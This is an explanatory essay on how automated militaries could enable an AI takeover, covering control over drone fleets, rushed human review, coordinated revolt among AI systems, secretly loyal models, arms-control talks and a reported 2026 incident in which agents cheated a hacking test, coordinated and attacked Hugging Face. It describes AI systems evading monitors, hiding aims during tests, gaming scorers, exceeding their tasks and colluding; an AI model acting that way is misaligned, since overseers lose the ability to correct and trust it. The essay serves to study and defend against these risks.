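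Factories can also switch to making weapons. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in shells and drones without needing defence workers. If two economies doubled their output every year, the one that started two years earlier would produce four times as much as the other.

Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that AIs could work with people, some of them unaware of what they were helping with, to make robots with back doors that would let the AIs take control later. An inspector who looked only for guns would miss the back doors.

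Military robots would still do more to win the opening battles, when soldiers would be trying to cut power lines and destroy factories, but civilian robots would be more useful for keeping the AI running afterwards.

### People could replace the missing robots

Cotra suggests that an AI might first reach a weaker kind of self-sufficiency, in which some people still do physical work under its direction. She thinks millions of robots and only thousands of humans might be enough. Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

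They disagree partly because a small amount of work can require many workers. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the job that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose an AI depends on 200,000 mines, power stations and other sites, and each needs one person on hand around the clock. With three shifts a day, that would take 600,000 people, even if each had almost nothing to do.

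The AI would have to keep those people alive, fed and obedient. Lee hopes people wouldn't tolerate this, though payment, threats or deception might get some of them to comply.

Forced workers can also do their jobs badly on purpose, and an AI that relied on people because its robots were clumsy might struggle to repair what they sabotaged. A few hundred workers at the only plant making a vital part could do more damage than 100,000 at mines the AI could do without. The AI would therefore have reason to automate the hardest-to-replace jobs first, and people would have the best chance of stopping it before it had done so.

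## How does the amount of control handed over change the risk?

The danger depends both on which decisions the AI makes and on whether people keep the means to overrule it. A few hundred workers at a vital factory would have power over even a very clever AI, because they could stop work. Armed forces can keep the same kind of power over their machines. If a navy let software choose every target in a battle but sailors kept the only supply of missiles, they could stop the attack by withholding them. They might be unable to stop it if the software controlled the ammunition, the passwords and the radios, even if a sailor was supposed to approve every shot.

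### What AI decides and what people keep

The smallest decision a military can hand to AI is about a single strike. Planning a mission is a larger decision, about what to look for, where and for how long. Planning a campaign is larger still, because it means deciding what hundreds of missions should achieve. The largest decision is whether to go to war. Russia's V2U drone seems to decide on single strikes by itself. No government has said that it lets AI run a campaign or start a war.

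An AI that makes bigger decisions can also more easily hide what it is doing. An officer can judge whether a single mission makes sense, but an AI that plans the whole campaign could make each of 500 missions look sensible and still leave the capital undefended at the end.

People can keep several means of overruling a military AI. They can hold the fuel, batteries and ammunition, the access codes that weapons need to work, and the power to change the software. They can also keep soldiers, ships and aircraft that work without AI. Some of these means act faster than others. A weapon that needs a fresh code for every shot stops firing as soon as people withhold the codes, while one with a full tank can carry on until the fuel runs out. Changing the software may not work if the AI can fake confirmation that the new version is running.

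Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A government that no longer chooses targets may still choose when to make peace. They also divide control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and any of these can fail. A stop code is useless if nobody notices anything wrong, if the officers who could send it can't agree, or if it arrives after the attack.

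### Ten thousand drones

A hypothetical country has 10,000 attack drones and one AI that helps direct them. Each drone can fly for an hour and destroys itself when it hits something. Ground crews send the drones out in waves of 1,000, up to three times a day, and recharge any that come back. The numbers are made up to make it easier to see what changes as people hand over more control.

In the most cautious version, the AI finds targets and a person approves each strike. If the AI stops obeying, it can hide real targets or propose false ones. Once the reviewers realise this, they stop approving and the attacks end. Five reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each target can approve 600 an hour, so an hour of successful deception could cause up to 600 wrong strikes. This assumes each drone has a lock that keeps its warhead from arming until a reviewer sends a code.

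People could instead mark out an area, set a time limit and say what the drones may attack, while keeping the power to recall them. The AI then picks its own targets. If it ignores the recall, people can stop the 1,000 drones already in the air only by shooting them down. But the batteries run out within an hour, and the crews can refuse to launch another wave.

A bolder government might let the AI assign all the missions while people control the supplies and codes. Each morning, an officer might issue codes that activate 3,000 drones for the day. A hostile AI could use those 3,000 before the codes expired, or 9,000 if nobody noticed for three days. The misuse would also be harder to notice, because only the AI would know the whole plan. If it requested extra batteries at a base near the capital, it could claim to expect an enemy attack there. Once people understood what was happening, though,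 they could stop issuing codes and withhold the batteries.

Finally, the AI could run everything, issuing the codes and updating the software while robots load the batteries. No human would be left who could refuse to do these jobs, so people would have to destroy the drones, their bases or their power supply with whatever forces the AI didn't control.

| Who controls the fleet | Drones a hostile AI could use | How people could stop it |
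|---|---|---|
| People approve each strike | Up to 600 an hour while reviewers are fooled | Stop approving |
| People set the area and time, and can recall | 1,000 | Keep the next wave on the ground |
| AI assigns missions, people hold supplies and codes | 3,000 for each day that nobody notices | Withhold codes and batteries |
| AI runs everything | All 10,000, plus any new ones | Attack the fleet |

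Letting the AI assign missions triples the damage it could do in its first day, compared with the fleet that people can recall. That could be a catastrophe, but the country could still end it. Giving the AI the supplies and codes as well could make the loss permanent, even though it adds hardly any military decisions, since the AI was already planning the missions. The decisions handed to an AI mostly affect how bad an accident or a revolt could be at the start, but whether people lose the war depends more on whether they can overrule it.

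The two are not fully separate. An AI that planned missions could recommend that the country automate its codes, and it might be able to give good military reasons. It would also know that revolting too soon would fail, so years of perfect obedience while people held the batteries would be weak evidence of how it would behave once they no longer did.

### When approval becomes a formality

Approving every strike looks like the safest arrangement, but it only works if the reviewers have time to think:

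reviewers needed = targets per hour × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to decide on each target, an army needs 5 reviewers to handle 600 proposed targets an hour and 50 to handle 6,000. Covering the higher rate around the clock in three shifts takes 150 people. If only five reviewers are on duty when the software proposes 6,000 targets an hour, each has three seconds per target.

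Even with 30 seconds per target, a reviewer can look at a picture but probably can't find out that part of a military compound has become a school. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an army needs 100 reviewers to check 600 targets an hour and 1,000 to check 6,000. With 1,000 reviewers, it has rebuilt much of the staff that the software was supposed to replace.

The best-known example of hurried approval is from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people were to be militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war, and that the army knew about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. They said an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising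 a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the reported error rate was right, roughly 3,700 of those names were mistakes. Even a careful check that the target was male could not catch a man the system had confused with someone else.

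More time doesn't solve the problem if people trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite good reason to doubt it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in 2024 with simulated drone strikes. Volunteers briefly saw pictures of enemies and allies, then decided whether to fire at one of them. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. When it disagreed, they switched about two-thirds of the time, although its advice was random. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, and their final choices only about 50%. The volunteers had been warned that the robot could be wrong, though they weren't soldiers and nobody's life was at stake.

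Familiarity with AI may affect how much people rely on it. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among people who knew more. Armies could therefore reduce over-reliance through training, though a short course might teach people just enough to make them rely on AI too much.

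A hostile AI would be harder to catch than a faulty one because its mistakes wouldn't be random. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong targets in an ordinary test. An AI that has watched them work for months could learn what the other 10% have in common and propose only targets like those.

An army can test whether the people who review its AI's targets are paying attention. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. Commanders could similarly add 100 false targets a week to the review queue, with a block to prevent any real attack on them. If reviewers approved 80 of the 100, their approval would be nearly worthless as a check. The commanders would have to hide the test from the AI as well as the reviewers, since an AI that recognised the false targets could warn the reviewers about them and so look trustworthy.

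### Would a machine have done what Petrov did?

People who want to keep humans in these decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983. He doubted the warning because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm.

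A simple program that passed on every alarm would have reported Petrov's false alarm as an attack, but today's language models can weigh context. A model given the same facts could identify five missiles as a strange first strike within seconds, and panic wouldn't affect it. Keeping a person in the chain doesn't guarantee the right decision either, because the outcome may depend on who that person is. Petrov called his decision a guess with about even odds, and he thought that his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have reported an attack.

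Asking a model what it would have done about the 1983 alarm proves little, because Petrov's decision and its outcome are in the training data. Simulated crises test models on situations that aren't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five models played national leaders. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In later experiments by Xu and colleagues, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Those models are now old and nothing real was at stake, so the results don't show what a current model would do in Petrov's position.

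If the threat is AI itself, good judgement isn't enough. Petrov wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but a misaligned AI could understand every detail he noticed and still report an attack if a war between two countries would help it. Better judgement makes a mistaken launch less likely, but its effect on the risk of a deliberate one depends on the AI's goals.

Petrov also did not control any missiles. He passed warnings up to people who could consult others before deciding whether to launch. His doubt might not have mattered if software had replaced those people. If software had replaced Petrov instead, they might never have learned that the warning was doubtful.

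### Why people hand over more than they planned

A country could intend to keep the codes for ever and still gradually lose control of them. Jamming cuts the drones off from the reviewers, so commanders let the drones finish attacks alone. The drones then need new missions faster than officers can write them, so software writes the missions. Soon the clerk who issues the daily codes is signing long lists that he can't check, and somebody suggests letting a program do it. Each step solves a real problem, and the people who approve it don't feel that they are giving an army to an AI.

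Armies already have reasons to take the early steps. The US Marine Corps is testing AI agents that help battalions and smaller units decide quickly when they lose contact with their commanders, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the war should end before AI began to influence battlefield decisions independently, which he thought might happen as early as 2027 (Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*).

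Rivals add to the pressure to hand over control. Bob Work, the US deputy defence secretary until 2017, asked how America would respond if its competitors built machines that decided faster than its own human-led forces, even if the machines decided badly. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he similarly complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times.

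An example with invented numbers shows why Work's question is hard to answer. Two countries each have a 50% chance of winning a war against the other. If only one hands decisions to AI, its chance rises to 70%. Each country that does so also adds 2 percentage points to the chance that AI takes over from everybody. If both do it, each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of a takeover has risen from zero to 4%.

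Both countries would be better off if neither had handed over decisions to AI. But a country that holds back alone cuts its chance of winning to 30% and reduces the risk of a takeover by only 2 percentage points. It will hand over the decisions unless its leaders think a takeover would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. They might well think that, but it would change their decision only if they also believed that holding back would really reduce the risk by 2 points.

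This assumes that AI wins wars, but an unreliable system could lose a battle, and commanders don't want weapons that might fire on their own troops. The pressure to hand over control should also be weaker for decisions where speed matters less, such as whether to start a campaign.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it increasingly essential for armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command. But they class keeping meaningful human control over that command as a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Designing a military drone, by comparison, is a "tame" problem. Their answer to the race is partly deterrence. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any project that looks too dangerous, because one country's loss of control over its AI would endanger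 all the others.

They list erosion as one way people could lose control of AI. Dependence can erode control even if people keep all the codes, because switching off the AI would seriously harm a country that relies on it. In the fleet example, letting the codes lapse would stop the drones but also leave the country open to any human enemy it was fighting at the time.

A government should switch off a suspicious AI when:

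chance that it is hostile × harm of a takeover > harm of switching it off

In a simple example, a takeover would do 100 units of harm, and grounding the military's AI-run drones would prevent it. If grounding them in the middle of a war would do 20 units of harm, the government should do it only when it thinks the chance that the AI is hostile is above 20%. If it has enough infantry and crewed aircraft to hold the front without drones, the harm might be 2 units, and it can act at 2%. Forces without AI are therefore useful even if they never fight it, because they let the government act on weaker evidence, and a hostile AI would find it much harder to keep suspicion below 2% than below 20%.

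*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes how dependence on AI might grow during a long war within a weak state. As officials and officers die or flee, the government uses AI to do their intelligence and coordination work. This leaves fewer people to notice when something goes wrong, work out which system caused it, or step in. The paper calls its hypothesis about losing control its most speculative and doesn't put numbers on it. The effect requires weaker states or armed groups to have highly capable AI, and it might reverse if AI helped human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

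### American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every strike, and an officer who decides where and when to release an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgement. The directive also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

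The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due in early September. Adevărul, citing The Washington Post, reports that it was still not public at the end of that month, and it seems not to have been released by early December. The White House memorandum also requires the armed forces to adopt "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It leaves commanders responsible for what happens.

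It is harder to tell how closely the Pentagon follows such principles. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, and an army can't correct a system it doesn't monitor, even if it holds all the codes. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects surveyed were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent them all.

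In June, the Russian site Life.ru reported Bloomberg's finding that AI is expected to play a larger part in choosing targets under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)), but a committee vote does not make them law. The Autonomous Warfare Command may change less than its name implies. In October, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as still a concept and said the Pentagon seemed to want to add autonomous systems to its existing forces rather than replace them. If so, America would keep many of the people it needs to switch off a suspicious AI.

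### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that make AI can also limit how armies use it. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, while officials said the law and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how soldiers fight.

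Anthropic refused to give way. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with links to foreign enemies. Anthropic went to court over it.

The June memorandum deals with the same issue, though it does not name Anthropic. It tells the armed forces to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent them from using it, or change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), describes it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, since it covers companies that repeatedly act against its policies and lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year.

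Unlike Anthropic's restriction on weapons, which was about the decisions AI makes, the memorandum's ban on outside switches is about who can overrule the AI. The ban could help or hurt people in a war against AI. A supplier that can shut down its model gives people one more way to stop it if it turns against them. But whoever hacked the supplier could use the same switch, and in Shulman's account of a takeover, the AI begins by hacking the company that trains it. Removing the supplier's switch is reasonable if the armed forces have a reliable one of their own, but otherwise there may be nobody who can turn the system off.

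### Talks between governments

In the highest-level agreement on human control, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a short political statement with no inspections, and it did not cover the information behind the decision. A president could still make the choice in person based on an AI's warning, damage estimate and list of options.

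Talks on other weapons have gone less well. In September 2026, diplomats met in Geneva to work on draft international rules. On the last day, the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours pressing for changes, according to Adevărul. The diplomats removed requirements that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack and that the weapons work predictably and reliably.

The November conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with the draft. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations, but Russia blocked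 the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

The United States was less opposed to a treaty than Russia, but it had proposed only five more years of expert talks leading to a non-binding document. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were stalling, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Press reports conflict on France and Germany. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares the reports, notes that the Guardian counted both among the countries that resisted a binding law, while NPR counted them among those that wanted a timetable for one.

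On 21 November, the conference agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, after some countries refused to accept the word "negotiate". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, reports that the result may carry no legal obligations and adds that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and wanted work to begin the following Monday (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

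China has supported a ban, but on very few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it called an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if it met all five of these conditions: it was lethal, worked without any human control, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could teach itself to do things people did not expect. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore not be banned, even if it chose every target itself.

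China's conditions at least mention whether people can stop the weapon, but most of the Geneva debate has been about who decides on a strike, because the diplomats mainly want to protect civilians in wars between people. A treaty that required a person to approve each attack could save many lives and still let a government give an AI control of its codes, supplies and software updates.

Governments would also have trouble checking whether others obeyed. During the Cold War, a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector could count drones and watch a person approve a strike, but the owner could remove the approval step with a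 software update once the inspector left.

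## Could a whole automated force turn at once?

In the fleet example, one AI directed all 10,000 drones. A real army would probably have many AI systems, and the first to disobey might have to fight the rest. People would lose only if enough of these systems turned against them together, or stood aside while others did.

### Why human armies rarely turn as a body

A general who plans a coup needs other people, and any of them can refuse, change sides or tell somebody. If each person he approaches has a 2% chance of reporting him, the plot has an 82% chance of staying secret if he approaches 10 people, but only a 13% chance if he approaches 100.

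The armed forces of established democracies rarely even attempt a coup. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a soldier who hates the government will probably do nothing if he thinks his colleagues would arrest him.

Successful plotters change what soldiers expect of each other. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explains this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. They may also summon the senior commanders, tell them everyone in the room has agreed, and see whether anybody objects. A minority can win this way because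 officers who oppose the coup can't tell how many of their colleagues also oppose it.

Soldiers also have to live in the country they have seized. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power amid widespread discontent. He attributes this to soldiers being part of the same society as everyone else.

Copies of one AI model would have no relatives in a crowd they were ordered to suppress. If something led one copy to disobey, it would probably lead others in the same situation to disobey too, without any copy having to risk recruiting the rest.

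### When AI systems guard one another

People might hope to catch a disobedient AI by having other AIs watch it, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) that they may have little choice. He imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software and would fight any war. Their work is too fast and complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by results and leave most of the monitoring to other AIs.

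Christiano doesn't think this arrangement is necessarily bad. If one AI misbehaves, others can oppose it or alert people. Even his optimistic futures include a period when AIs could take over if they all acted together but don't want to. The danger is that the monitoring AIs might fail at the same time as the AIs they monitor.

Suppose an AI that plans missions has a 5% chance of turning hostile, and a second AI that reviews its plans would miss the problem 10% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that a hostile plan gets through is 0.5%. If both run the same model, and the flaw that turns the planner hostile also makes the reviewer approve its plans, the chance is 5%, the same as with no reviewer.

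Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent. He also thought people would probably be all right if every existing deep-learning system turned on them at once. But that was in early 2023, three years before American forces reportedly used a language model to help choose targets in Iran.

### Ten parts of a force

Suppose a force has ten equal parts, and each has a 5% chance of disobeying at some critical moment. If the causes are independent, the chance that five or more parts disobey is:

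P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k), for k = 5 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k parts out of ten. If the parts act independently, the chance is about 6 in 100,000. If all ten run one model with the same flaw, they all obey or all disobey, so the chance is 5 in 100, almost 800 times higher.

Even a small shared risk makes a big difference. In the middle row of the table, a shared flaw has a 1% chance of turning the whole force, and the rest of each part's 5% risk comes from separate causes.

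| Why parts disobey | At least one disobeys | Five or more disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 40% | 0.006% |
| Mostly separate causes, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 34% | 1% |
| One model with one flaw | 5% | 5% |

The 5% is invented, but it is the same in every row, so an army that tested its ten parts one at a time would find them equally reliable in all three cases. The army would also get less warning in the bottom row, because all ten parts share one flaw and the first mutiny would involve all of them. If the causes were separate, there would be a good chance that one part would disobey while the others still obeyed, and people could investigate.

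### What makes failures coincide

Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share its mistakes. A flaw might stay hidden until a particular situation triggers it, and the outbreak of a war could put every copy in that situation within the same hour. Models from different companies may also share flaws, since their makers train them with similar methods and on much of the same text. How often this happens is uncertain, so an army that buys from two suppliers can't assume it is in the top row of the table.

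Software updates can also make failures coincide, because a single update could change the behaviour of every robot overnight. Retraining a human army takes months, and soldiers may object to what they are taught.

Forethought adds that one AI developer might get so far ahead that its systems design most military AI. If those systems worked in a hurry, they might reuse the same software everywhere, and a few weaknesses could then expose most of the force to intruders. An intruder wouldn't need to control the whole force, because disabling some machines would make it easier to win with the others. The machines could all have been loyal until the intrusion, which would itself be the shared cause.

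### Hidden loyalties

Someone could also build the shared flaw on purpose. Forethought describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces employees with AI systems that obey only him. He tells them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. The army becomes involved only years later, when the company's AI helps to build military robots. The robots pass the army's safety tests and then carry out a coup.

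When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions. Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, though detection methods should improve too.

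The plotter might not need many robots, just as the coups that Forethought mentions needed only a few battalions. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

If one part in ten can win while the other nine do nothing, the table's first column matters more than the second, and ten separate causes are the most dangerous case, at 40%. Engineers might design robots to stop and wait when their orders conflict, as a safety measure, but a small disloyal group could win if every loyal robot did this.

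Much of this would also apply to a misaligned AI acting without human plotters. It could hide its aims during tests and, if it helped build its successors, pass those aims on to them. Like plotters using a radio station, it could also tell everyone that a coup had already won broad support. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI that advises the whole military to make it say this, but a misaligned adviser could do so without being hacked.

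A misaligned AI would face other difficulties that a human plotter would not. Aims that arise by accident might differ between models, whereas the company head deliberately gives all his systems the same one. Soldiers might also be less willing to surrender to a machine than to a person, so an AI might want a human to take power first. Forethought notes that people could stage a coup with AI they wrongly believed was loyal, and might rule for a while before the AI removed them.

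### Would the machines cooperate?

An army's AI systems might not act as a single enemy. They could have different aims, and each would have only the information that reached it. If one wanted to revolt, it would have to find out whether others would join, and the system it asked might report it. An invitation to revolt could also be a test set by people.

Christiano thinks AI systems that could take over only by acting together would face much the same problem as human rebels. None has reason to start a revolt while it expects the others to crush it. But if each comes to expect the others to join, they may all revolt, even though their aims haven't changed.

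A simple rule shows how sure an AI would need to be. It gains from joining only if:

chance that enough others join × gain from success > chance that too few join × loss from failure

If an AI would lose four times as much from a failed revolt as it would gain from a successful one, it should join only when it is more than 80% sure that enough others will. An army of such AIs could stay obedient for years even if many of them would prefer to be in charge.

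Christiano suggests several things that could upset this balance. A war makes it harder for people to notice strange behaviour and respond. AIs could also tell one another that it is time to turn, or a few could act first and convince other AIs that people are losing control.

How far a revolt spreads can depend on small differences. Suppose that one of ten AIs will revolt on its own, a second will join once it sees one other revolt, a third once it sees two, and so on. Then all ten revolt. But if the second AI needs to see two others revolt before it joins, only the first revolts.

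Copies of one model might all respond in the same way. If each waited for five others to turn first, none would turn. But a copy might not need to wait, because it could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place. The coordination objection is therefore weaker when an army uses one model everywhere than when it uses unrelated AIs.

The systems would also need aims they could pursue together. If each AI only wanted to briefly control its own computer and give itself a perfect score, Christiano would expect small, local failures that people could learn from.

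### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers evidence on whether separate AI agents would join forces. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra, Greenblatt and a third investigator spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing the records.

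The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had meant them to take separately. Many had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat, which led them to a shared message board that another agent had started. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but a paper about the test had led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

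About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes had the same idea without any contact. The one that started the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. Two agents created personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, and METR thinks they did so independently. Agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

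On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent acknowledged that the hack was outside its assignment, but continued because its task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". This looks a lot like the spreading revolt that Christiano described.

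The incident also weakens the argument that AI agents would be too selfish to cooperate. METR didn't notice agents leaving the work to others. Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the group. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances.

Their cooperation was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered. A second accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted response. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These problems wasted effort and caused arguments but didn't prevent the attack.

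Few agents refused to take part. METR quotes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed, although agents on the board were already hacking. None of the agents tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent even considered it. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. If 700 human plotters each had a 2% chance of talking, the chance of all of them keeping quiet would be less than one in a million.

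The investigation also faced Christiano's problem of AI watching AI. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

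These results don't show that 90% of a robot army would join a mutiny. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that found the message board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards against hacking. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

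The agents had no weapons and were trying to pass a test, not take power. They often thought about how to get past automated checks, but very rarely about how to hide from people. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

They also depended on computers that other people controlled. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects something outside the agents shut them down. The attack lost most of its momentum, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

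Developers can use incidents like this to train AI systems to behave better, but Christiano warned that such training could go wrong. An AI penalised whenever people catch it misbehaving might learn to behave, or it might learn to misbehave only when people can't correct it afterwards. He thought it was unclear which would happen. In either case, an army that bought the AI would see no small mutinies.

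## Could automated forces make humans harder to defeat?

If an automated army has no small mutinies, the reason might be that it is loyal. A hostile AI would then have to fight the machines as well as human soldiers, and the machines could react as fast as it attacked. Some people who worry about AI takeover therefore see reasons to automate defence.

### More robots instead of cleverer AI

Greenblatt thinks large robot armies moderately raise the chance of an AI catastrophe, mainly by making a violent takeover easier. But he also sees a weak argument in their favour, which is that robots might make less intelligent AI useful for defence sooner, so people might not need to build such powerful AI to deal with other dangers.

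Suppose a hostile AI has seized a data centre. A government could ask a far cleverer AI to invent a way of stopping it, or it could send thousands of robots, run by an AI no cleverer than a competent officer, to surround the building and cut the power. People could check the plan for the robots much more easily than the invention.

The table reuses the earlier comparison of attackers' invented chances of a successful takeover. It adds a 2% chance that a modest AI is hostile and a 15% chance that a strong one is, both also invented, and assumes that a hostile AI always revolts.

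| Defence | Chance the AI is hostile | Chance its revolt succeeds | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI without a robot army | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Modest AI with a robot army | 2% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Strong AI with a robot army | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |

With these numbers, using robots instead of a strong AI makes people much safer, while adding robots to a strong AI makes people less safe. A government in an arms race would be tempted to combine the two, because better AI would make its robots fight better.

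### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader case for defence. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should be able to protect itself better.

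To counter the biological weapons in AI 2027, Buterin suggests several measures. Cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

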